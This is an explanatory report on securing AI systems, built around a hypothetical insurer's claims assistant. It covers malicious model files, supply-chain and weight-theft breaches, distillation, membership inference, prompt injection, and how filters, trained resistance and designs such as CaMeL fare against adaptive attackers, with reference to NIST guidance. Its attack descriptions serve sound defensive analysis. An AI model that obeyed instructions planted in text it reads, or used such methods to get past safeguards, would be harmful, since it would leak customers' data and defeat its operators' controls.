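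Many developers save models with pickle, a feature of the programming language Python. Besides the model's parameters, which are numbers, a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries them out as it loads the file. An instruction can call almost any function, including one that runs a command on the computer. Loading a malicious model can therefore install a program before anyone uses the model.

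An attacker can exploit this by uploading a file to a public site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, and waiting for someone to load it. The code then runs with that person's access. If the person is a data scientist at the insurer, that access may include customer data and the company's cloud accounts. *Models Are Codes* (2024) lists theft of sensitive information and ransomware among the possible results, and describes scanning tools that several companies have built to catch such files.

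Scanners miss some malicious model files. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found malicious code in two models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not marked as unsafe. The code opened a connection to a fixed internet address. CyberScoop reported that the company's analyst thought the files looked more like a trial of a new method than an active attack. Other finds look more serious. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes model files on sites including Hugging Face that downloaded and ran remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control the computer. In one case the attacker had hidden the controlling server behind a legitimate network service.

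Some newer formats store only numbers and settings, which removes this danger, but the software that loads a model can also have flaws. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a setting that is supposed to stop it from running code supplied with a model. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers disclosed a way around this setting in June 2026. A month later, Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) described a flaw in another library that let a malicious model file run an attacker's code. The library's developers have fixed that flaw.

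An AI system also depends on packages (ready-made pieces of software) and on connectors, the programs that link a model to tools such as the insurer's customer database. A tampered connector could copy every record that passes through it while the model keeps working normally. In autumn 2026 an attacker tampered with an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an extension store run by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises Cursor's account. Cursor had given a supplier, Fireworks AI, a key to a collection of records from its coding agents. Someone used the key to open the collection, found login credentials in the records, and from there reached the extension.

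Attackers also target the sites that distribute models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported in July that an intruder had accessed internal datasets and several credentials. The company described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents and found no evidence of tampering with public models.

Security teams already know the usual signs of a malicious file, such as a laptop contacting an unknown server seconds after its owner loads a model. The security team has the record of that connection, and the AI team should know which file was loaded and where it came from. But a clean scan is not evidence that a model has no backdoor, because scanners look for harmful instructions, and a backdoor learned from poisoned data consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model.

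### Stolen weights

An attacker who can read the storage holding a model's parameters, also called weights, can copy them like any other file. The attacker can then run the model without the developer's monitoring or train away its restrictions. Having the weights also gives the attacker white-box knowledge of the model's internals, which makes evasion attacks easier.

The breaches at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, are a current example. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks discovered on 6 October 2026 that criminals had used its internal credentials, and that on 23 October attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted its development machines. The next day they used that access to run their own program on those machines. For a limited set of accounts, the intruders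 reached what the company called "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). The secrets were passwords and keys that programs use to log in.

Nobody has reported the theft of a finished model, and the criminals may not have wanted the weights. Fireworks linked the breaches to "LLMjacking", in which thieves steal access to language models and resell it while the victim pays for the computing. Greig cites investigators at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant who saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, so the victim's finance department may well be the first to notice such a theft.

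Accounts of what leaked also differ. Fireworks said it had no evidence that prompts or outputs had leaked, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the company's notice. Notion, a Fireworks customer that makes workplace software, said the exposed data included transcripts of conversations with its AI. Both statements could be true, because Notion had used Fireworks to classify records of how its customers used AI, and those records might have counted as a dataset rather than as prompts or outputs.

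Most of the evidence in a case like this is in access logs, which belong to the security team, but the logs are not always enough. David reports that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had set up for Fireworks, and that Uber's alerts never went off. The AI team can explain what the stolen files were, for instance whether an "incomplete model" was an abandoned experiment or a product due for release next month.

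### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can copy part of what a model does without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually to make a smaller and cheaper version of its own product. A competitor can do the same with somebody else's model, using only accounts, money and a large number of questions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation attacks on its model Claude. By Anthropic's count, they collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected more than 13 million of them, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

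Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed, and individual prompts also looked innocent. Anthropic noticed a pattern across accounts, including shared payment methods, synchronised timing and near-identical requests aimed at one ability, such as writing code. Detecting such a pattern requires people who can link accounts and people who can recognise what a set of prompts would be useful for, so a developer's security and AI teams each hold part of the evidence.

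Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and uses the same post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. But three US agencies supported the accusation on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory that named the same companies and three others, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies acknowledged that distillation also has legitimate uses, but said these campaigns were malicious and on an industrial scale. TechRadar reported that China's embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations of this kind. The number of exchanges does not show how much the copying improved the companies' models, which is probably the most disputed point.

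### Working out who was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a model's training data included a particular record. The answer can itself be sensitive. If the insurer trained a model only on claims for a certain illness, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the data learns about the neighbour's illness.

The attack works because a model usually fits the records it trained on slightly better than similar records it has never seen. The attacker needs the person's record, or a good guess at it, and a way to measure the model's confidence. He submits the record and compares the model's confidence with that of substitute models he trained without the record. Unusually high confidence suggests that the record was in the training data.

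A match only suggests that a person was in the training data. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the data, and the method flags half of those 100 and 5% of the rest. It flags 50 people correctly and 495 wrongly, so a flagged person has only about a 9% chance of having been in the data. Attackers get more reliable results when they set a stricter threshold and accept that they will miss most of the people who were in the data. They also do better against a model that trained many times over on few records, so the insurer's small fraud model may reveal more about its training data than its supplier's huge language model.

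Knowledge of membership inference comes mostly from research rather than incidents. A real attack could easily go unnoticed because the queries look like normal use. The security team may have the query log, but only the AI team can say whether the targeted record was in the training data. The AI team can also run the attack on its own model before release, which is likely to be more informative than waiting for signs of a real one.

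### Which attacks exist only because models learn

Stealing a model's weights is an ordinary breach in which the stolen file is a model. Malicious model files, packages and connectors are also ordinary attacks, since they run an attacker's code as infected software always has. An unauthorised change to a document that the assistant looks up is an ordinary breach too.

Membership inference and backdoors from poisoned training data are possible only because a model learns from data. Copying a model through its answers also depends on learning, because each answer can serve as a training example for another model. By contrast, a rival who wanted to copy the insurer's payment software by watching what it did would have to write a new program by hand.

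A single intrusion can combine an ordinary break-in with an attack on what a model learns. For example, a criminal might use a stolen password to add examples to the training data for the insurer's fraud model. Changing the password keeps the criminal out but doesn't repair the model, and neither does deleting the examples. The insurer has to retrain the model without them or go back to a version from before the break-in.

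## Which security controls carry over to AI systems

Security controls are safeguards that prevent attacks, detect them or limit the damage. Some work on AI systems unchanged, some need adapting, and a few have no close precedent in cybersecurity. Changing a stolen password, for example, works just as well when the password protects an AI system, but few security teams have ever retrained a model because somebody corrupted its data.

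### Controls that work unchanged

Authentication verifies the identity of people and programs. At the insurer, a second login step on the page where staff edit the assistant's standing instructions would stop most thieves who have only a password. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, and it protects stored model weights as it does any other file. Network separation limits which machines can connect to each other. If the computer on which the insurer tries out downloaded models cannot reach the internet or the customer database, a malicious model file can access little data worth stealing and cannot send it over the internet.

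These measures matter even for the most advanced systems. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary advice for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The advice builds on the CSF. The agencies write that incidents with such agents show the importance of traditional security practice but also raise new considerations, mostly because the agents act on their own and have advanced hacking skills.

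None of the three controls would stop the email with the planted instruction, because the attack uses only the access and connections the insurer has given the assistant.

### Why the NCSC advises containment

Programmers have largely cured SQL injection, an older attack in which website visitors typed database commands into a form, but prompt injection may never have a complete cure. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (8 December 2025), David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that a database treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Training the model, marking outside text as data and screening for attacks all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks.

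The NCSC post compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its access on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The post advises making attacks less likely and limiting their effects, mainly with fixed safeguards that don't depend on a language model. An organisation that cannot accept the remaining risk may have to do the job without a language model.

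Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, find the comparison with SQL injection more helpful than the NCSC does. In their account, attempts to recognise malicious database queries failed, and a structural separation succeeded. They accept that nobody can build that separation inside a language model, and propose building it into the software around the model. Their employer, LaunchSafe, develops security tools of this kind. Their practical advice is still close to the NCSC's.

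### Controls that need adapting

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. This is fairly easy for a payroll program, which does the same thing every month. But the claims assistant's task depends on each email it receives, so the insurer gave it access to every customer's records.

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The insurer's software would identify the customer who sent the email, then let the assistant open only that customer's records until it had finished with the email. A request for anyone else's records would fail, whatever the model had output. Because attackers can fake an email address, the new control would still depend on ordinary authentication to verify the sender.

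Telling the assistant in its standing instructions to open only the sender's records is much weaker. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the training organisation SANS and the cloud provider AWS consider such instructions only suggestions. Both organisations recommend default-deny, where the software refuses every action that nobody has expressly allowed.

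Logging also needs to cover more. A conventional log might show that the assistant opened a record at 10:02, but an investigator also needs the email that led to the request. The NCSC post suggests recording tool use and possibly the model's full input and output. It also recommends investigating failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. A request for another customer's record that the restricted lookup refused would be a useful warning. The drawback is that the log will contain medical reports and perhaps login credentials, as Cursor's agent records did.

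Filters for email attachments often look for files already known to be malicious. A filter for prompt injection could similarly look for known phrases, but David C warns against relying on this, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Other filters use a model to judge whether a text contains an attack. These can catch wordings that nobody has listed, but they also make mistakes.

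### What a 99% filter lets through

Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it stops all of 500 attempts is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

On average, five get through.

An email that passes the filter succeeds only if the model follows the instructions planted in it. If the model does so 5% of the time, only one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, and the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts falls to about 22%. This assumes that the filter and the model fail independently. NIST (2025) warns in its classification of attacks that detectors built on language models may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. In the worst case, every wording that gets past the filter also works on the model, and the chance goes back to 99.3%.

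The attempts aren't independent either. A filter with fixed rules that blocks an email once will block it all 500 times. Even when the attacks vary, some tasks are harder to hijack than others. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

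An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, had an automated attacker try to extract secrets from a chatbot's standing instructions. It made ten attempts per round, revising them after each one. Five defences that relied on a model failed after 39 to 277 rounds. In each case the attacker made little progress for a long time and then obtained nearly everything in one round. A tester who stopped after 25 rounds would have seen partial leaks but no complete failure.

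### Why a model cannot be patched like code

If the insurer's lookup tool returns the wrong file because it searches by surname, a programmer can find the faulty line and make the tool search by policy number. The same request will then return the right file every time.

A model's tendency to follow instructions planted in emails comes from its parameters, often many billions of them, rather than from a line of code. The parameters involved also help it follow legitimate instructions. The developer can train the model further on examples of an attack paired with the right response. The model will then probably resist that attack and similar ones, but it may still follow the same instruction worded differently. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that this kind of training remains brittle when the examples cover too few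 of the strategies attackers use.

Retraining can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. A model retrained to disregard instructions in emails might fail to act when a customer writes, "Please use my new address." The developer therefore has to retest the model's ordinary work as well as its resistance to the attack. The insurer usually cannot retrain a supplier's model and has to wait for a new version, which may behave differently in other ways.

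When programmers patch conventional software, they can read the changed lines and trace what depends on them, although patches sometimes miss a variant of a flaw or break another function. Nobody can yet reliably trace the effects of retraining a model. But much of an AI system is conventional code, which programmers can patch without retraining the model. After an attack like EchoLeak, for example, they can stop the software from loading images from unknown servers.

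### Controls with no close precedent

Training a model to resist attacks is new to most security teams. It can lower the success rate of an attack everywhere the model runs, without any work by the deployer, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse.

Testing has changed too, because a model can respond differently to the same email. A conventional software test usually passes or fails, but a tester attacking a model has to repeat each attack and estimate its success rate. Suppose the insurer's testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail. This would still happen about 5% of the time if the true success rate were 1%, so they can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below 1%. They would need about 3,000 attempts, all failed, to be as confident that it is below 0.1%.

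Even if 3,000 attacks fail, the testers learn little about kinds of attack they didn't try. NIST cautions that tests measure a model at one moment and may miss weaknesses that an attacker with more time, money or luck would find. It recommends continuing to test after deployment.

### Comparing filters, model training and system design

The security a defence adds has to be weighed against the work it stops the system from doing. An assistant that ignored every email, for example, would be safe from attacks sent by email but couldn't help with email. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured both security and the ability to do ordinary work for several defences on AgentDojo, the test framework that CAISI also used. Their version had 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases, and the agent used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

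| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 49.2% | 81.7% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after outside text | 44.6% | 87.6% |
| Detector | A separate model screens outside text for instructions | 9.5% | 40.1% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against rules derived from the task | 11.5% | 78.2% |
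| CaMeL | Fixes the plan before reading outside text and restricts where data can go | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| KAIROS | Holds doubtful actions back until a second model has judged them | 2.7% | 85.1% |

Hempel and colleagues developed KAIROS, which performed best overall in this comparison, and they ran each configuration only once. The attacks were fixed in advance and GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so the differences between defences are more informative than the exact rates.

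The detector blocked four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the agent then completed only half as many tasks. A filter can block attacks while disrupting fewer tasks. *CT0* (2026) tested two filters on 64 attacks and 32 ordinary tasks. Without a filter, 16 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 23 tasks. With the first filter, 4 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 13 tasks. With the second, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. The test included only two fixed kinds of attack.

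Filters can also check the system's replies. Deep and colleagues found only one defence for which they counted no leaks, a simple program that blocked any reply containing text from the standing instructions. They ran 15,000 attacks on configurations that included it. However, their scoring program also looked for exact text, so a secret in an altered form could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such safeguards. Filtering replies is still sound for data with a fixed form. For example, the insurer could block any reply that contains a policy number belonging to someone other than the recipient.

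Hempel's comparison did not include a model trained specifically to resist injection. Narisetty and colleagues summarise separate tests of two training methods designed for this, StruQ and SecAlign, whose developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. When attackers adapted to the defences, their success rate on one benchmark reached about 100% against StruQ and 88% against SecAlign. On another benchmark, it was 46% against SecAlign. Models trained with either method also became less useful under attack.

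CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, assumes that a model will sometimes be fooled. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the design. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to answer a customer's latest email about a claim:

1. A planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the claim number, looks up the claim, drafts a reply and sends it to the customer.
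2. Conventional software runs the program and operates the tools.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the claim number.
4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

A planted instruction might make the second model return the wrong claim number, but it cannot add a step to the program. If that number belongs to another customer's claim, the policy can stop the software from sending the details.

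Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces performance vary widely. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers reported that agents completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens. Later tests found much larger losses. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports 37.5% task completion with CaMeL's policy checks on, and describes the checks as so strict that they make many tasks impossible. Performance also depends on the model, and results collected in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) range from 1.4% on travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 81.4% on office tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the losses will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, which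 seems likely, although better models won't help with tasks that the policy forbids.

This design also suits some tasks poorly. If a customer writes to change her address, text from outside has to determine what the system does. CaMeL can require an employee's approval for the change, but people who approve requests all day may stop reading them. CaMeL also does not prevent a poisoned document from producing a false answer about what a policy covers, because it controls the system's actions but does not check whether what the model writes is true.

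### How defences fared against adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker studies how a defence responds and changes the attack accordingly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reported success rates above 90% against most of the defences it tested, although the defences' developers had originally reported rates near zero. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites another 2025 evaluation, in which adaptive attacks got past each of the eight defences tested more than half the time. Most of these defences depended on a model or detector recognising an attack.

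Defences that limit actions have resisted attacks better so far, but there is less evidence for them. Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS against an attacker that rewrote its instructions over six rounds. The attacker succeeded in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. Published success rates for the same test were 7.7% against Progent and 15.4% against the detector. The attacks that succeeded against KAIROS involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the second model treated the attacker's text as what the user wanted.

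Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open-weight model. It cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. Their own adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, but they acknowledge that it may have been weak. Under attack, the agent completed 27% of its tasks with Progent, compared with 45% without it.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) concludes that prompt injection remains unsolved, even in newer models, and finds that models resist attacks less well as the attacking model gets stronger. A defence can therefore become less effective as attackers get better models, even if the system it protects doesn't change.

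### NIST's proof about guardrails

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof about guardrails, the rules and filters that stop an AI system from responding to forbidden prompts. In NIST's view, the proof supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems instead of taking a "one and done" approach. The proof appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026.

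Vassilev assumes a policy that divides prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones, and a program, the checker, that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. Vassilev also assumes, at first, that prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited. Under these assumptions there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to the start of a forbidden prompt creates a new forbidden prompt.

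The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement. It uses the statement "no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs the prompt *x*". Only finitely many programs are that short, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. A program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker verifies the statement. Storing *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, so when *n* is large the whole program is much shorter than *n* bits. If it output a prompt, it would disprove the statement that the checker had just verified. The checker therefore cannot verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, even when it is true. A second theorem extends the result to real systems, which limit the length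 of a prompt.

Vassilev concludes from this that some prompt will always get past any finite set of guardrails. The conclusion seems to go further than the theorem. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about program length, not whether a prompt is harmful, and it concerns prompts that the policy already blocks. A filter that refused every message would let no attack through, though it would make the system unusable. The wider conclusion relies more on the paper's point that the ambiguity of language offers practically endless ways to hide a harmful request. The tests with adaptive attackers are probably better evidence for the wider conclusion than the theorem.

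Even if the conclusion is right, the insurer can't use it to work out how often attacks on its assistant will succeed, how long an attacker would need or which supplier's model is safer. The proof contains no method for finding a prompt that works. It also doesn't imply that a successful prompt can make a system do whatever the attacker wants. If the lookup tool opens only the sender's own records, an attacker who fools the model still can't use the tool to open anyone else's.

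According to NIST, Vassilev recommends that red teams search constantly for new attacks, that developers update guardrails against those attacks, and that organisations be ready to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

### Which team has the knowledge to run each control

Few of these controls need only one team's knowledge:

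| Control | What the security team knows | What the AI team knows |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication, encryption and network separation | How to set them up and run them | Which models, datasets and connectors need protection |
| Least privilege for agents | How to enforce access rules outside the model | Which records and tools each task needs |
| Logging | How to store logs safely and spot suspicious activity | Which inputs, tool calls and model versions explain a result |
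| Filtering | What current attacks look like | How many ordinary messages the filter blocks by mistake |
| Patching the surrounding software | Which flaws are urgent | Whether the assistant still behaves properly afterwards |
| Training a model to resist attacks | Which new attacks to include | How to train the model and check for side effects |
| Statistical testing | How a real attacker would adapt | How many attempts a reliable estimate needs |
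| Designs such as CaMeL | Which flows of data to forbid | How to divide a task into steps without making it impossible |

When the insurer uses a supplier's model, the supplier has most of the knowledge needed to retrain it. The insurer's own teams can do the most by controlling what the assistant can access. If the security team set the access rules alone, it might block old claims that the assistant needs to answer questions about new ones. If the AI team set them alone, it might open the whole database to stop lookups from failing.

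## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework says about security

NIST wrote the AI RMF as a list of results for organisations to achieve, and leaves the choice of safeguards to them and to more detailed guidance. The framework therefore contains no access rules like those the insurer's two teams would have to agree on.

### Functions, categories and subcategories

Congress directed NIST to write the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), NIST spent 18 months drafting it, with extensive comments from government, industry and civil society.

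The four functions are divided into 19 categories, and the categories into 72 subcategories. For example, MEASURE 2, a category in the Measure function, is on evaluating AI systems for the qualities that make them trustworthy. It has 13 subcategories, and MEASURE 2.7 is the one on security.

Each subcategory describes an outcome, such as having an inventory of the organisation's AI systems, rather than prescribing a control, such as a second login step. NIST calls the framework "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive". An organisation may use some or all of the subcategories, and NIST expects most to start with Govern and continue with Map. An online companion, the AI RMF Playbook, suggests ways to reach the outcomes, and these suggestions are also voluntary.

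NIST also doesn't set an organisation's risk tolerance, which is how much risk it will bear to achieve its goals. The insurer might accept an occasional rude reply but no leaked medical reports. It has to follow any limits in law or industry rules and set its own where there are none.

### Security as one of seven characteristics

NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- It does its job correctly and consistently ("valid and reliable").
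- It does not endanger people, property or the environment ("safe").
- It withstands attacks and other unexpected events ("secure and resilient").
- People can find out how the organisation built it and who answers for it ("accountable and transparent").
- People can understand how it reached an output and what the output means ("explainable and interpretable").
- It protects people's privacy ("privacy-enhanced").
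- It treats people fairly, and the organisation keeps harmful bias in check ("fair").

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, and writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". An assistant that gives customers wrong answers about flood cover would not be trustworthy, even if its security were good.

NIST defines a secure system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. A resilient system withstands unexpected events, or at least fails safely and returns to normal. Security includes resilience, but also covers avoiding, protecting against and responding to attacks.

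An organisation needs resilience even when nobody attacks it. Suppose the supplier's model goes offline the morning after a storm. The insurer's service is resilient if its software passes incoming emails to employees to answer by hand, rather than leaving them unread until the model comes back. Guarding the insurer's records well does not provide this resilience.

The assistant had permission to open the record, so the definition of security covers the planted instruction only if "unauthorised use" includes a stranger steering the assistant. NIST's discussion of resilience fits the attack better, since it extends to "unexpected or adversarial use" of a model or its data. The framework, published only two months after the release of ChatGPT, mentions evasion, poisoning and the theft of models and training data, but not prompt injection.

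### Conflicts between security and other characteristics

NIST warns that improving one characteristic of trustworthy AI can weaken another. Its examples mostly concern privacy, accuracy and interpretability. It also advises organisations to consider the need to protect proprietary information when they address transparency, and this need is close to a security concern.

If the insurer's assistant recommends refusing a claim, the customer may want to know why. Publishing the assistant's standing instructions, tools and filter rules would help explain the recommendation, but would also save an attacker a lot of guessing. The insurer could instead tell the customer which facts and policy terms led to the recommendation, and keep the filter rules private.

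Secrecy can also harm security. NIST points out that it is hard to determine whether an opaque system is secure. Outside researchers found EchoLeak, for example, and they had to study how Copilot worked to do so.

Security can also conflict with privacy and fairness. A full log of the assistant's inputs helps investigators but stores customers' medical reports. A filter that treats blunt commands as a sign of attack might delay more emails from people writing in their second language. The insurer can measure both effects. But as NIST acknowledges, measurement doesn't determine which characteristic should take priority, so the insurer has to decide and be able to justify its choice.

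### The subcategories that touch security

MEASURE 2.7 is the only one of the 72 subcategories that mentions security by name, but several others apply to it:

| Subcategory | Outcome in brief | What it could mean at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 2.1 | Roles and "lines of communication" are clear and documented | The AI team knows whom to call when a customer receives someone else's record |
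| GOVERN 6.1 | Policies address AI risks from third parties | The insurer checks a connector's origin before installing it |
| GOVERN 6.2 | "Contingency processes" exist for failures in high-risk third-party systems | Employees can answer claims without the supplier's model |
| MEASURE 2.4 | The organisation monitors how the system behaves in use | Someone reviews the record requests that the lookup tool refused |
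| MANAGE 2.3 | Staff follow procedures when they discover a "previously unknown risk" | A new kind of planted instruction sets off an agreed response |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Named people can "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a misbehaving system | An employee on duty at night can stop the assistant from sending email |
| MANAGE 3.1 and 3.2 | The organisation monitors third-party resources and pre-trained models | The AI team retests the assistant when the supplier updates its model |
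| MANAGE 4.1 | Monitoring plans cover incident response, recovery and changes to the system | The insurer can return to last week's standing instructions |
| MANAGE 4.3 | The organisation tracks incidents and tells the people affected | The customer whose record leaked hears about it from the insurer |

The MANAGE subcategories apply to both attacks and malfunctions. MANAGE 2.4, for instance, covers any system that behaves in ways "inconsistent with intended use", whatever the cause. This is useful to the insurer, which may have to stop the assistant before it knows whether anyone attacked it.

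The framework is less helpful on who should do this work. GOVERN 2.1 calls for clear roles without assigning them to any team. An appendix describes the people involved in AI, from data scientists to trade associations, but does not list security staff. It mentions security only as one of the subjects that impact assessors examine. An AI team that used the appendix to choose whom to invite to a planning meeting could easily leave out the CISO.

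### Applying MEASURE 2.7 to the claims assistant

An organisation meets MEASURE 2.7 if it has evaluated and documented the system's security and resilience "as identified in the MAP function". If nobody at the insurer noted under Map that a customer's email can carry instructions, the testers could check the login page and the mail server, file a report and satisfy that wording. So the two teams need to agree on a list of possible attacks before testing begins. NIST's new classification of attacks is a reasonable starting point, since NIST intends it to inform future guides to assessing the security of AI systems.

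The AI RMF does not specify what evidence to collect. Together with its neighbouring subcategories, though, MEASURE 2.7 suggests a file like this:

1. A diagram of what the assistant reads, which records it can open and what it can send, with a list of possible attacks and the harm each could do.
2. A test plan that records the versions of the model, standing instructions and tools. MEASURE 2.3 calls for conditions similar to real use, so the testers attack a full copy of the assistant, with invented customers in its database.
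3. Results for each kind of harm, with leaked records counted separately from rude replies. MEASURE 1.3 calls for assessors who did not build the system.
4. Proof that the conventional controls work, for example that the lookup tool refuses requests for anyone but the sender.
5. The results of a resilience exercise, in which staff switch the assistant off, answer emails by hand and restore an earlier version, while someone times each step.
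6. A list of what the insurer could not test, which MEASURE 1.1 requires. One entry would be whether someone poisoned the supplier's pre-training data.
7. The events that trigger a new test, such as a model update, a new tool or a newly published attack.

The supplier's test results belong in the file but can't replace the rest of it, because the supplier did not test the insurer's lookup tool or its access rules.

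Suppose the insurer tolerates one leak per 1,000 planted instructions. To confirm with 95% confidence that the leak rate is no higher, the testers would need 3,000 attempts with no leaks, or about 4,750 with at most one. But even at one leak per 1,000 attempts, an attacker who sends 500 emails has about a 39% chance of success, if the attempts are independent. A tolerance per attempt therefore seems a poor choice for serious harms. The insurer would do better to decide that the lookup tool must never open another customer's record, and test that rule directly.

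MEASURE 2.7 also does not require a good result, so an insurer that documented an attack success rate of 81% would still have evaluated its system. MEASURE 2.6, the subcategory on safety, is stricter because the organisation has to demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can fail safely. For security, the organisation decides whether to proceed with deployment under MANAGE 1.1 and how to respond to the risk under MANAGE 1.3, which lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting as options. The insurer could mitigate the risk by restricting the lookup tool, or avoid much of it by having employees send the replies.

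### What NIST leaves to other guidance

For security, NIST refers readers of the AI RMF to its other frameworks, including the CSF and the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for writing software with fewer flaws. Organisations can use these when they carry out the Map, Measure and Manage functions. The CSF is fairly easy to combine with the AI RMF because both divide their functions into categories and subcategories.

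NIST also advises managing AI risks together with cybersecurity and privacy risks. In October, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft that encourages organisations to combine information about all their technology risks, including those from AI, and to express it in financial, mission and reputational terms. The insurer's executives could then compare the likely cost of a leak through the assistant with that of a week without the claims system.

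However, in Appendix B of the AI RMF, NIST acknowledges that the guidance available before January 2023 did not fully address evasion, model extraction (copying a model through its answers), membership inference or attacks on availability. The guidance also did not account for the many points at which an AI system can be attacked, or for models trained outside an organisation's own security controls and then fine-tuned for a new purpose. This last gap would affect the insurer if it fine-tuned its supplier's model.

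The appendix also explains why AI systems are harder to test than other software. Standards for testing them are underdeveloped, deciding what to test can be difficult, and changes during training can fundamentally alter a system's performance.

In 2023, NIST referred readers to security frameworks that it considered incomplete for AI. It has since published its classification of attacks and is working on the Cyber AI Profile and the control overlays.

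### The older Risk Management Framework

One of the documents NIST refers readers to is the Risk Management Framework (RMF), SP 800-37, which is older than the AI RMF and separate from it despite the similar name. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* gives the full title of its second revision as *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*. MITRE explains that US federal departments and agencies generally follow the RMF to secure their information systems, using controls from NIST's catalogue SP 800-53. The RMF covers security and privacy for information systems of all kinds, whereas the AI RMF covers all seven characteristics but only for AI.

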